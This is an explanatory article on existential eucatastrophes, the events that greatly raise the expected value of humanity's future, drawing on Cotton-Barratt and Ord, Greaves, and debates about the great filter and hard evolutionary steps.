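# Existential eucatastrophes: events that greatly raise the expected value of the future, and how they compare with catastrophes

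## What an existential eucatastrophe is

An existential eucatastrophe is an event after which the expected value of humanity's long-term future is much greater than before. The opposite is an existential catastrophe, which destroys a large fraction of that expected value. Human extinction is the best-known kind. Cotton-Barratt and Ord introduced the idea of an existential eucatastrophe in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), a four-page report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. They hoped that naming such events would help people judge better what to pursue.

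### Expected value and existential risk

An expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the future can go either well, which is worth 100 and has a probability of 60%, or badly, which is worth 10 and has a probability of 40%. The expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10, or 64. This number describes the prospect before anyone knows which future will come, though neither future is worth 64. If the probability of the good future rises to 80%, the expected value rises to 82.

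The units for measuring the future's value are arbitrary, but the zero point can have a definite meaning. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves defines the value of humanity's future as what the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. A future worth 0 is then no better than such an extinction.

Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. People who value future generations give it great weight because so many people could live in the future. Suppose a trillion people will live if humanity avoids an early end. Lowering the probability of that end by one in a million would then save a million lives on average. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) argues that, under many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value.

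The view that extinction would be an existential catastrophe is most natural for someone who thinks the goodness of the world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. As Greaves points out, it is less clear what to say about extinction if morality is about making particular people better off, or if preventing suffering matters far more than adding happiness. Some people even think early extinction would be good on balance, because of what humans do to other species. But Greaves expects that most people with these views would still want a word for outcomes such as a permanent worldwide tyranny.

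### Three definitions of catastrophe

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also use tyranny to show a problem with the simplest definition, which counts an event as an existential catastrophe only if it leaves humanity with no living descendants. They like this definition's clarity, and they advise people who mean extinction to say "extinction risk" instead of using jargon, but they worry about what the definition leaves out. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion and leaves no chance of escape. Thousands of years later, ash from a supervolcano makes agriculture fail for decades, and everyone dies. By the simplest definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe. But the regime did most of the damage, because once it had control, it was only a matter of time before something killed everyone.

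Greaves mentions less dramatic cases of the same kind. In one, a small population survives a nuclear war or pandemic at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. In another, climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can feed but doesn't bring extinction any closer.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, defined it from the start to cover more than extinction. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* included outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, alongside those that would annihilate it, and his 2013 wording is much the same. He wrote that a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. The inescapable regime qualifies from the day it takes power, which is the answer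 Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change one detail, giving humanity a slight chance of escaping the totalitarian regime. It seems wrong to deny that this regime is an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to avoid it as to avoid the inescapable one. But if people do escape, calling it an existential catastrophe becomes very odd, because the loss was not permanent. They explain the difficulty by saying that potential "isn't binary", so the regime can reduce humanity's potential without eliminating it.

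Greaves thinks that "potential" in Bostrom's definition should be read as the plain expected value of the future, and she rejects two other readings. The first is the value of the best future that is still possible. A regime with a 1% chance of overthrow leaves the best future possible, so it would not reduce potential at all. (Strictly, not even extinction would, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom back in place.) The second is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best course open to it. That assumption rules out the permanent dictatorships that people worry about, because under a dictatorship humanity falls far short of its best.

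Cotton-Barratt and Ord reach the same conclusion more directly. They define an existential catastrophe as any event that causes the loss of "a large fraction of expected value". They use "value" to mean whatever we care about and want in the world, and "expected" refers to objective probabilities.

### The escape, in numbers

Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth 0, and the regime, once in power, has a 1% chance of falling. Suppose also, for simplicity, that people were certain to stay free before the takeover, so the expected value of the future was 100. The takeover reduces it to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1. This 99% loss makes the takeover an existential catastrophe, even if the regime later falls.

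If the hope of escape then disappears, expected value drops from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as a further existential catastrophe because it destroys everything that was left, even though the loss is only 1 point, compared with 99 in the first catastrophe. If people escape instead, expected value climbs from 1 back to 100, its level before the first catastrophe. This climb led Cotton-Barratt and Ord to the concept of an existential eucatastrophe, an event that leaves "much more expected value after the event than before".

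Greaves thinks the pair of terms is useful in just this kind of case. On the evidence available at the time, avoiding the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice, but its effects turned out to be far less bad than anyone had reason to expect. Calling the escape a eucatastrophe lets someone make both claims.

On the day after the takeover, people have a 1% chance of gaining 99 points and a 99% chance of losing 1. These cancel exactly because the expected value of 1 already includes the chance of escape. A eucatastrophe is therefore always somewhat surprising. The more likely a good event is, the more of its value is already in the baseline (the expected value before the event), and the less it adds when it happens.

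This definition assumes that the future has a well-defined expected value, but Anders Sandberg points out that it might not. If value has no upper limit and enormous values are too probable, the expected value can be infinite or undefined, and "much more" then has no meaning. In *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, Sandberg suggests comparing the whole probability distribution of value instead. One prospect is better than another if, for every level of value, it has at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and a higher chance for some level. This comparison still works when expected values are infinite or undefined, but it leaves many pairs of prospects unranked.

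### Tolkien's word, and the argument over the name

J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" by putting the Greek *eu-*, meaning good, in front of "catastrophe" in its old sense of a sudden turn in a story. According to the Tolkien scholar Verlyn Flieger, he gave a lecture on fairy tales at the University of St Andrews in March 1939 and published a much expanded version in 1947 as the essay *On Fairy Stories*. In the essay, Tolkien calls tragedy the true form of drama and says he needs a new word for its opposite, which he thinks is the true form of the fairy-story. Eucatastrophe is the "sudden joyous 'turn'" near the end of a tale, a grace "never to be counted on to recur". The turn depends on a real possibility of sorrow and failure, which he calls "dyscatastrophe".

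Tolkien returned to the word "eucatastrophe" in a letter to his son Christopher. According to the reference site Tolkien Gateway, he had heard a story in a sermon that seemed to be heading for a sad ending, and its unhoped-for happy ending moved him deeply. In the letter, eucatastrophe is partly an emotion, a joy so piercing that it brings tears.

For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, as for Tolkien, a eucatastrophe is a turn for the better, but it doesn't have to move anyone to tears. Their main example from the past is the origin of life, which no one was around to witness. Their definition still partly fits Tolkien's phrase "never to be counted on", since an event that everyone could count on would raise expected value very little.

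They also wanted a word for the chance of such an event, to match "risk", but English has no ordinary word for the chance of a good thing. Early drafts used "existential eucatastrophe", until someone warned them that most readers would see "catastrophe" inside an obscure word and assume it meant something bad. So they chose "existential hope".

The name "existential hope" met objections within days. In *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause?*, posted in January 2015, Cotton-Barratt asked whether raising existential hope deserved the attention of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. A commenter complained that the phrase sounds like the opposite of existential despair, not of existential risk, and would add to a confusion that was already common. A commenter also said that "existential risk" had once sounded like something out of existentialism,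 and that "astronomical risks" and "astronomical benefits" would have been better. Defenders of the name conceded the point about despair but didn't think it fatal. Others suggested "existential reward", "existential opportunity" and "existential dream", though one reply was that a dream doesn't sound like something that can increase or decrease. Some years later the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, offered a bounty of about $500 for a replacement for "eucatastrophe", because people kept hearing "catastrophe" in it. Greaves still used "eucatastrophe", Tolkien's word, in 2023.

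"Existential hope" has also taken on a second, looser meaning. The Foresight Institute, in *The Existential Hope Podcast*, uses it as the title of a programme that maps attractive futures and the breakthroughs they would need, in fields from longevity to space. The Future of Life Institute, in *Foresight Institute* (2026), recommended a grant of $485,000 to expand the programme. Here the phrase means something like optimism about the long-term future. Sandberg would resist even that gloss, because optimism is a general belief that good things are likely, whereas a person can hope for something they think is unlikely. In the 2015 report, existential hope is a probability rather than a state of mind, so even a pessimist can work to raise it.

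On LessWrong, another discussion forum, readers of a post with the same title as the report, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, criticized the concept more than the name. One objected that the definitions depend entirely on the slippery word "value", so that for Christians, irrefutable proof that their religion was a hoax might count as an existential catastrophe. The reply was that value had been left subjective on purpose. Another reader doubted that the terminology would help anyone. This reader argued that most of our influence over the future will come when someone builds advanced AI, and that at that point it is better for people to cooperate on avoiding disaster than to "all try to create personal eucatastrophes". The reply was that the main thing is indeed whether there will be a long future, but that people who think only about risks may concentrate too much on tackling each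 risk directly, when they would do better to aim for a good intermediate state of the world.

### How high the bar is

"Much more" is vague, so Greaves makes it more precise. She requires the gain to be comparable to the existing expected value of humanity's future, or greater, so that the event at least roughly doubles that value. She also mentions a stricter option, due to Ord, that requires a gain many times the existing value. For catastrophes, she thinks a 90% loss is a sensible threshold and that 50% would also be reasonable.

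In the earlier example, the future is worth 100 with a probability of 60% and 10 otherwise, so its expected value is 64. If an event guarantees the worse outcome, expected value falls to 10, a loss of 84%, which is a catastrophe on the 50% threshold. If an event guarantees the better outcome, expected value rises to 100, a gain of 56%. That is well short of doubling, though a loose reading of "comparable" might include it. More generally, if no future is worse than extinction, expected value before an event is at least the event's probability multiplied by expected value after it. So an event that doubles expected value had at most a one-in-two chance of happening, and an event that multiplies it by ten had at most a one-in-ten chance. For people who are already confident that the future will go very well, there is little room for an event to raise its expected value greatly.

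Many excellent things also fail the test because people already expect them to happen eventually. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post proposed whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a person's brain as software) and full automation of the work needed to keep everyone in comfort. The reply accepted that either would massively raise expected value in the medium term, but said the long-term effect was much less certain because people would expect to develop both at some point anyway.

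Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a million years ahead of it, and that full automation makes every year after its arrival twice as good. If someone's efforts bring automation forward by forty years, those forty years are twice as good as they would have been, but the value of the whole future rises by only about 0.002%. This could be the best thing that ever happened for the people alive in those years, but the gain is far too small to count as an existential eucatastrophe.

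The same goes for much of another commenter's wish list, which ranged from drought-resistant crops to an end to anonymous shell companies. Cotton-Barratt instead suggested governance with more concern for the long term, which might lower existential risk from then on, and a shift in values that makes it normal to care about avoiding suffering, which might make vast future suffering less likely. To count as existential eucatastrophes, these would have to change how the long-term future goes, not just bring benefits sooner.

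Greaves lists the successful settlement of space, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced AI as possible future eucatastrophes. Most of the discussion is about two candidates. One is aligned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people that reliably pursues what its makers, or humanity, would want. The other is the settlement of other planets, which could make room for far more people and might let humanity survive a disaster on Earth. Judging whether either would be a eucatastrophe requires asking whether it would have happened anyway and how much of its value the baseline already includes.

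## How to tell whether an event counts

To tell whether an event is an existential eucatastrophe, someone has to compare the expected value of the future before and after it. The result depends on which probabilities they use and how they think the event changes them, and different choices can give opposite answers for the same event. Greaves discusses these choices mainly for catastrophes, but most of her reasoning also applies to eucatastrophes.

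### Value as it turns out

The simplest choice is to judge an event by its actual results rather than by expectations. An existential catastrophe would then be an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, and a eucatastrophe would be one that causes a gain of similar size. On this reading, a totalitarian takeover that people later escape was never an existential catastrophe, although nobody could have known that at the time.

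Greaves worries about what this reading implies for trivial acts. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road. This slightly changes the stranger's day, which changes who is born later, and a century later one of those people sets up a permanent world dictatorship. Judged by its results, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. If that person had prevented a dictatorship instead, helping would have been a eucatastrophe. Greaves finds this kind of verdict "arguably a little strange" but harmless. No one could have foreseen the outcome, and refusing to help was just as likely to end in disaster, so nobody has a reason to act differently because of it.

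One possible repair is to count only the harm that is part of the event itself, so that the road-crossing caused a catastrophe but was not one. This works for the Boxing Day tsunami, since we naturally count the deaths as part of the tsunami. But it would exclude existential catastrophes, which do most of their damage afterwards, across the whole of the future. It would also exclude the origin of life, since the first self-copying molecules presumably had no value in themselves. The other repair is to require that the results be reasonably predictable from the event. Greaves thinks that anyone who adds this requirement might as well use expected value.

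### Whose probabilities, and what "brings about" means

Greaves prefers to use evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly the available evidence supports a claim, rather than a person's own degrees of belief, which can shift for bad reasons. She says a tingle in the little finger is not an existential catastrophe just because it makes someone far more pessimistic about humanity. Likewise, a good night's sleep is not a eucatastrophe just because it makes someone more optimistic. Whether an event counts will still depend on who is judging it and when, because people have different evidence and evidence changes.

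To tell whether an event brings about a gain, Greaves takes the probabilities that the judge has now, supposes that the event happens, and works out expected value on that supposition. Testing instead whether the judge's probabilities improve after the event causes problems, most clearly with extinction, which leaves no judge whose probabilities could get worse.

We can suppose that an event happens either by conditioning or by counterfactual imaging. Conditioning discards every possible world in which the event doesn't happen and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Counterfactual imaging instead moves the probability of each world without the event to the worlds that would have come about if the event had happened, and leaves unchanged everything the event would not have affected.

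The distinction comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. You can take a closed box alone or also take a smaller prize beside it. A very reliable predictor has put a fortune in the box only if it predicted that you would leave the smaller prize. Leaving the prize is excellent evidence that the fortune is there, but doesn't cause it to be there. Conditioning takes into account everything your choice is evidence for, including what it doesn't cause, while imaging takes into account only what the choice would cause.

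### Learning that the future is safe

Greaves tests both methods on a case she calls Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, a resistance forms, and people have good reason to hope that they will overthrow the regime in their lifetimes. But the regime has powerful AI that makes its rule permanent, and only its inner core knows this. Then everyone else finds out. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and people merely learned later that it was permanent.

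Suppose people's evidence gave a 10% chance that the regime was permanent, and that the future is worth 100 if they overthrow it and 0 otherwise. Before the discovery, expected value is 90. Conditioning on the discovery leaves almost only worlds in which the regime is permanent, so expected value falls to about 0 and the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. With imaging, expected value stays at 90, because finding convincing evidence that a regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent. In nine cases out of ten, the evidence would be misleading.

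The same thing can happen with good news. In the takeover with a 1% chance of escape, expected value is 1. Suppose people learn that the regime's AI has a hidden flaw that will bring the regime down within ten years. Conditioning on this discovery raises expected value to about 100, which makes the discovery an enormous eucatastrophe. But the flaw already existed, and learning about it didn't rescue anyone, so imaging leaves expected value at 1.

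Imaging has the awkward consequence that people who hear of the discovery and then watch the regime collapse never live through an event that counts as a eucatastrophe on their evidence at the time. The fall of the regime is the eucatastrophe on the evidence they had before the discovery, but afterwards they already expect the fall, so it adds nothing to the expected value of the future.

Greaves also considers a kind of objective chance that belongs to large-scale descriptions of the world. A fair coin has a one-in-two chance of landing heads in this sense, even if the laws of physics already settle how it will land. President Kennedy was talking about such a chance when he put the risk of all-out nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". These chances can change without anyone noticing, so we can directly compare expected value before and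 after an event. In Secret lock-in, the chance of recovery collapses at the takeover, and the later discovery can't reduce it further. With the hidden flaw, the chance of recovery was high throughout, so the takeover wasn't an existential catastrophe, however hopeless it looked, and neither the discovery nor the fall is a eucatastrophe.

It is hard to say which large-scale description determines the chances, since psychology, biology and social science might all give different ones. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities with imaging because they avoid this problem, but she thinks it would also be reasonable to use the chances.

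Readers on LessWrong had already raised the learning problem in 2015, in the thread about Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report. One imagined people who think a comet strike is unlikely, then become nearly certain that a comet will hit the Earth unless they act. If expected value depends on what people know, this change is itself a catastrophe and something to avoid. Another reader concluded that people should keep expected value high by never looking into existential risks. Cotton-Barratt replied that the report specified objective probabilities so that such discoveries would not count as catastrophes. When a reader asked where objective probabilities come from, he suggested imagining an outside observer who is well but not perfectly informed.

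This reply mostly shifts the problem, because whether an event counts now depends on how much the observer knows, much as it depends on the level of description in Greaves's version. Some news will still surprise a well-informed observer and look like a gain or a loss. But if the observer knew everything and physics were deterministic, nothing would be a surprise and no event could change expected value.

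A comet example also shows why the choice between conditioning and imaging matters for decisions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a comet is on course to kill everyone. If one is, astronomers have a 50% chance of spotting it in time, and people then have an 80% chance of deflecting it. If a safe future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 90 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 80 = 94. Conditioning on an announcement that astronomers have spotted a comet lowers this to 80. Imaging keeps the chance of a comet at 10% and supposes that astronomers would spot it, which raises the expected value to 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 98, and this is the figure needed to decide whether to pay for a telescope that would spot such comets.

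### An event and its absence

Greaves offers a simple model of how gains and losses are related. Let S be something that would make the future much better, and suppose that even without S the future would be much better than extinction. Greaves gives no numbers, but suppose the future is worth 100 with S, 10 without it, and 0 if humanity goes extinct at once. The gains and losses then depend heavily on how likely S was to begin with.

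| Probability of S | Expected value now | If S happens | If S doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | rises by 45 (82%) | falls by 45 (82%) |
| 95% | 95.5 | rises by 4.5 (5%) | falls by 85.5 (90%) |
| 2% | 11.8 | rises by 88.2 (747%) | falls by 1.8 (15%) |

If S has a 50% chance of happening, it is a eucatastrophe on a fairly loose reading, and its absence is a catastrophe. Making S more likely therefore both lowers existential risk and raises existential hope. If S has a 95% chance, it is close to the status quo. Losing it would be a catastrophe, but getting it would not be a eucatastrophe, so making S more likely counts only as reducing risk. If S has a 2% chance, making it more likely counts only as raising hope.

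But raising the probability of S by one percentage point adds 0.9 to expected value whether S starts at 2%, 50% or 95%. The starting probability may affect how hard it is to gain that point, but someone who compares two projects by asking which one aims at a eucatastrophe could be comparing only their starting probabilities.

Greaves adds that founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is clearly an event, but never founding one is not, because there is no moment at which it happens. Someone could therefore call settlement a eucatastrophe without calling its absence a catastrophe, even where the arithmetic is symmetrical. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of a planet on which life could have arisen but never did. They find it much clearer to say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe than that it suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years. A particular event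 that made settlement far less likely could still be a catastrophe.

The overlap also undermines a contrast that Cotton-Barratt and Ord draw at the end of their 2015 report. They say that people who try to avert specific threats are reducing existential risk, while people who try to prepare the world well for any obstacle are increasing existential hope. Greaves finds the link between preparation and hope obscure. If the obstacles are further dangers of existential catastrophe, preparing for them is a general way of reducing risk.

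### How likely a eucatastrophe can be

Two results follow from this model by simple algebra, though neither is in Greaves's paper. Write p for the probability of S, A for the value of the future with S and B for its value without S. The baseline is pA + (1 − p)B. If S happens, the gain over the baseline is (1 − p)(A − B). If it doesn't, the loss is p(A − B). Therefore:

p × gain = (1 − p) × loss

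In the bottom row of the table, 0.02 × 88.2 and 0.98 × 1.8 both equal 1.764. An unlikely event can greatly raise expected value if it happens, while expected value falls only slightly if it doesn't, because people hardly expected it. The equation also supports a point Greaves makes in defence of conditioning, since it shows that the possible good and bad news, weighted by probability, balance exactly before anyone looks. She says that calling the discovery in Secret lock-in a catastrophe would not lead anyone to waste resources on preventing it, because there is plausibly no way to make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely.

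If B is not negative, S can multiply expected value by at most 1/p, as mentioned earlier, so S can double expected value only if p is one half or less. This limit doesn't hold if B is negative, meaning that the alternative is worse than extinction. For example, if B is −50 and p is 60%, the baseline is 60 − 20 = 40, and S raises it to 100, a gain of 150%. So people who fear futures full of suffering can regard even a likely escape from them as a eucatastrophe.

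Both results assume conditioning and can fail with imaging. In the comet example, the announcement has a 5% chance. Imaging on it raises expected value by 4 points, and imaging on its absence lowers expected value by 4, from 94 to 90. Weighted by probability, the gain is 0.2 and the loss is 3.8, so the two sides of the equation are not equal.

The size of the threshold matters too. At 50% in the table, S and its absence move expected value by the same 45 points, but the loss is more than half the baseline, while the gain is too small to double it. If no future is worse than extinction, a loss can't exceed 100%, but a gain has no upper limit. To treat gains and losses alike, it makes more sense to compare multiples, so that doubling is the counterpart of a 50% loss and a tenfold increase is that of a 90% loss. If the thresholds are doubling and halving, S and its absence both qualify only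 when the probability of S is between about 11% and 44%. If the thresholds are tenfold changes, neither ever qualifies, because the future without S is still worth a tenth of the future with it.

Greaves words the required gain in two ways, as "comparable to" the baseline or "many times" the baseline. The stricter wording, "many times", would cover escapes from nearly hopeless situations and little else that people could plan for. "Comparable to" would cover more events, including some that people already thought had a fair chance of happening.

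Greaves would also require a catastrophe to do permanent damage. She imagines a sadist who creates so many tortured people this century that they outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200, when life returns to normal. The loss could be as large as in an extinction, but it would be temporary, unlike the losses that people who study existential risk worry about. A benefactor who created an equally brief burst of happy lives could likewise double the expected value of the future. Applied to gains, her condition would exclude this case and keep the focus on events that improve the whole future.

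### Candidates from the past

Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that the origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe and that multicellular life and intelligence may have been others, "to the extent that they were not inevitable". Greaves adds the industrial revolution. Everyone now knows that these events happened, so supposing that they did changes no probabilities today. Greaves discusses the same problem for a dictatorship that everyone has known about for years, and answers it by using the probabilities from before the event. Nobody existed to have evidence before life began, so for that case objective chances seem a more natural choice than probabilities based on evidence.

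If a good future requires a step, completing that step multiplies expected value by one over its prior probability. Suppose a future worth 100 requires two steps, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Expected value starts at 0.0001, rises to 0.1 after the first step and reaches 100 after the second. Each step multiplies expected value by a thousand, though nearly all of the absolute increase comes from the second. If either step had been almost certain, completing it would have barely raised expected value.

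The idea of a great filter suggests that at least one step from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across the universe is very improbable. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, lists nine steps: a suitable star system, a self-copying molecule, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and an explosion of colonisation. Nothing around the billion trillion stars in view seems to have completed all nine, so a filter somewhere along the way must stop almost everything. Critics object that astronomers have barely begun to search. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, reply that the argument survives because a colonisation explosion would have been easy to detect by now.

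Passing a filter is a eucatastrophe almost by definition, but the filter may still lie ahead of us, so Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, hoped that probes would find Mars sterile. If life had arisen independently on two neighbouring planets, its origin would probably be easy, and the filter would more likely be in our future. Finding Mars sterile would be a case of learning good news without causing it, because the discovery would raise the expected value we assign to humanity's future but would not make anyone safer.

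The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983, from timing alone, that our origin was improbable. Intelligent life appeared on Earth about halfway through the Sun's lifetime of roughly ten billion years. Evolution and the burning of stars are separate processes, so there is no obvious reason for them to take similar amounts of time. If intelligence usually evolves much faster than stars age, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do mostly produce it late in their star's lifetime. Carter concluded that our history must include one or more "hard steps", which are essential for intelligence and would typically take longer than the time available.

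Hanson explains the mathematics with locks. Suppose you have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, one after another, and they take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. You will almost always fail, but when you succeed, the two hardest locks take about 0.24 hours each on average, and about 0.24 hours are left over. The time that a hard step took is therefore almost no evidence of how hard it was. A fossil record could look much the same whether a step had a one-in-ten chance or a one-in-a-trillion chance, even though this difference greatly affects the size of the eucatastrophe.

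Earth's remaining habitable time gives a clue to the number of hard steps. If there were n steps, that time should be about 1/(n + 1) of the whole habitable period. Carter thought that life on Earth could last as long as the Sun, which suggested one or two steps. Later climate models left only about a billion years, which raised estimates to four or more. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) estimates a longer future for the biosphere, which lowers the number again, but notes that even a single hard step can be arbitrarily improbable.

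In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues tried to estimate how unlikely intelligent life was to evolve on Earth. They began with very wide uncertainty about how long each evolutionary transition would typically take, then updated on the fossil dates, allowing for the fact that only planets where intelligence evolved have observers. In a model with three transitions, they put over 90% of the probability on rates that would give intelligence less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving on Earth in time. Much of this result came from their starting assumptions, which put about half of the probability on such rates before they used any dates. They acknowledge that the dates fit long and extremely long waiting times equally well.

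### The challenge to hard steps

Geobiologists and astronomers have since proposed that there were no hard steps at all, in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues 2024, published in *Science Advances* in February 2025). They examine the five most popular candidates: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have arisen only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable. But a step could also look unique because its rivals died out without leaving fossils, or because the first lineage to succeed took all the available space. Life may even have destroyed the conditions it needed to arise by filling the air with oxygen.

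One example is an amoeba that acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestor of plants did something similar. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died a billion years earlier, biologists would probably think the ancestor of plants had done something unique.

Mills and colleagues explain humans' late arrival by how slowly the environment changed. Humans need at least half of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 9% of Earth's history. On this view, each evolutionary step toward humans came fairly soon after conditions first allowed it. If so, the steps were likely once they were possible, and few of them would have been eucatastrophes.

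They say that they have not refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires that oxygen was likely to rise; otherwise there is still an improbable step, but it is geological rather than biological. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a version of the oxygen explanation, in which the last two transitions were impossible until oxygen levels rose. They still found a probability of over 60% that the transition rates gave intelligence less than a one-in-a-trillion chance, though this again depends on their starting assumptions. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson replies that a model with roughly three to nine hard steps still explains most of the facts reasonably well, and that it needs fewer if life spent part of the time waiting for the right conditions.

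### What our existence can tell us

Bostrom explains why the evolution of intelligent life on Earth is weak evidence about how likely it is to evolve on a suitable planet. Whether intelligent life evolves on a good share of suitable planets or on one in a million billion, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it evolved. As long as there are enough planets for it to evolve on a few of them, both hypotheses predict what we see.

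*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) disputes this for the origin of life. It argues that we should assess the probability from before life arose, when Earth was a typical planet of its kind, and concludes that life probably starts quickly on such planets. But we are asking about Earth because life arose here, rather than having picked it in advance, and that is the selection effect Bostrom has in mind.

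The self-indication assumption also treats our existence as evidence, by giving more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. It strongly favours worlds where intelligence evolves easily, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that it would undermine their result. They set it aside partly because it also supports almost any theory, however bizarre, that posits enough observers.

The date of life's origin is more informative than the fact that life began. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) puts the odds in favour of a rapid process at 8.7 to 1, if chemical traces from 4.1 billion years ago are really signs of life. This estimate allows for the fact that life had to begin early enough for intelligence to follow. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would want evidence of life within about five million years of the Earth becoming habitable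 before concluding that life's origin was not extremely rare. Part of the wider dispute may be about which facts to treat as background and which as new data. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) shows that two seemingly rival formulas for this evidence are compatible and differ only in that choice.

So the origin of life may have been the greatest eucatastrophe in Earth's history, or it may have been almost inevitable. Multicellular life is a much weaker candidate, because it evolved more than 40 times. Animals, whose cells can swallow other cells, are a narrower and less certain case. The complex cell from which all plants, animals and fungi descend is a better candidate than either, though Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't mention it. Wilman and colleagues report that it is the most commonly suggested filter in our past, although some biologists doubt that it was unique.

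Intelligence is harder to judge. Of the perhaps 50 billion species that have lived on Earth, only ours has built a technological civilisation. But crows use tools and octopuses solve problems, and Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have driven out other hominins who could have followed the same path. Bostrom notes that our species evolved from earlier hominins quickly by geological standards, whereas a hard step should usually take a long time.

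By that test the industrial revolution is an even weaker candidate, since it came only about 200,000 years after *Homo sapiens* appeared. It may still have been a narrow opportunity that humanity could have missed for good. But if another society would have industrialised a thousand years later, the delay would have used up only a millionth of the billion years or so that the Earth may have left for complex life. Industry also made nuclear weapons and engineered diseases possible. Even if industrialisation was far from inevitable, it counts as a eucatastrophe only if the futures it made possible are worth much more, on average, than the long and probably safer future of a world without it.

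## The case for seeking large gains in their own right

Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude from their definition that people should look for eucatastrophes to bring about, just as they look for catastrophes to prevent. They admit that this idea is not entirely new. As they read Bostrom, he measures the future against the best that humanity could reach, so missing a eucatastrophe already counts as a catastrophe. They still favor a separate search because we think more naturally about things that happen than about things that don't, so we can overlook a missed gain even if it lowers the expected value of the future as much as a disaster would.

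A commenter on the LessWrong thread about Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report offered a far-fetched example of how a missed gain can be harder to notice than a catastrophe. A radio message arrives from an alien craft that passed the solar system a few thousand years ago, looking for intelligent life. If people reply within ten years, the craft might turn back, but after that it will be out of range. The aliens might destroy the Earth, or they might raise humanity to their own level. The mistake would be obvious if people replied and the aliens attacked, but if people stayed silent and the aliens would have helped, nobody would ever learn what they had lost.

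This argument is stronger when combined with Greaves's model, in which an extra percentage point of probability is worth the same whether a good outcome starts at 2% or at 95%. Someone who finds projects by asking what could go wrong will notice the outcome at 95%, because losing it would be a disaster, but not the one at 2%, because nobody is counting on it. If most people search this way, more of the easy opportunities will remain among the unlikely gains, and some of those opportunities won't recur. The argument doesn't assume that a gain matters more than a loss of the same size.

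But the 2015 report supports the premise about attention only with the example of a lifeless planet. An outcome may also have a 2% chance because nobody can do much about it, in which case people are right to ignore it. Greaves says the value of pursuing eucatastrophes depends on whether any are plausible, how much we can raise their chances and at what cost, but she leaves these questions open.

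### Settling for a comfortable world

David Manheim, who studies long-term risks, argues in the Foresight Institute podcast episode *Eucatastrophes & Dynamic Stability* that avoiding existential catastrophe is critical, but so is avoiding stasis and "locking in the existentially wasteful status quo". A commenter in the LessWrong thread similarly argued that humanity may have only a small chance of spreading through the galaxy, but that this chance could hold much of the future's expected value. Getting stuck on a path that rules it out would then be a catastrophe, even if billions of people went on living good lives.

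Suppose a comfortable world that never changes is worth 10. If people keep their options open, they have a 5% chance of a future worth 1,000 and otherwise end up in the comfortable world. The expected value is 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 10 = 59.5. Settling permanently for comfort reduces it to 10, a loss of 83%, though nobody is worse off when the choice is made.

The conclusion depends heavily on how good the best futures are. If the better future is worth 20 instead of 1,000, keeping options open is worth 10.5, barely more than settling. Accepting even a 5% risk of extinction to escape stasis would then be a mistake, whereas at 1,000 people could accept a risk of up to 83%. So someone can agree with Manheim that stasis wastes a great deal and still reject a particular way of escaping it as too dangerous.

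### Does being prepared raise existential hope?

When Cotton-Barratt announced the report, he illustrated the contrast he and Ord drew between averting specific threats and preparing for anything. He said the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, was reducing risk, while Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was increasing hope. He added that if MIRI was trying to build a safe AI, it was increasing hope too.

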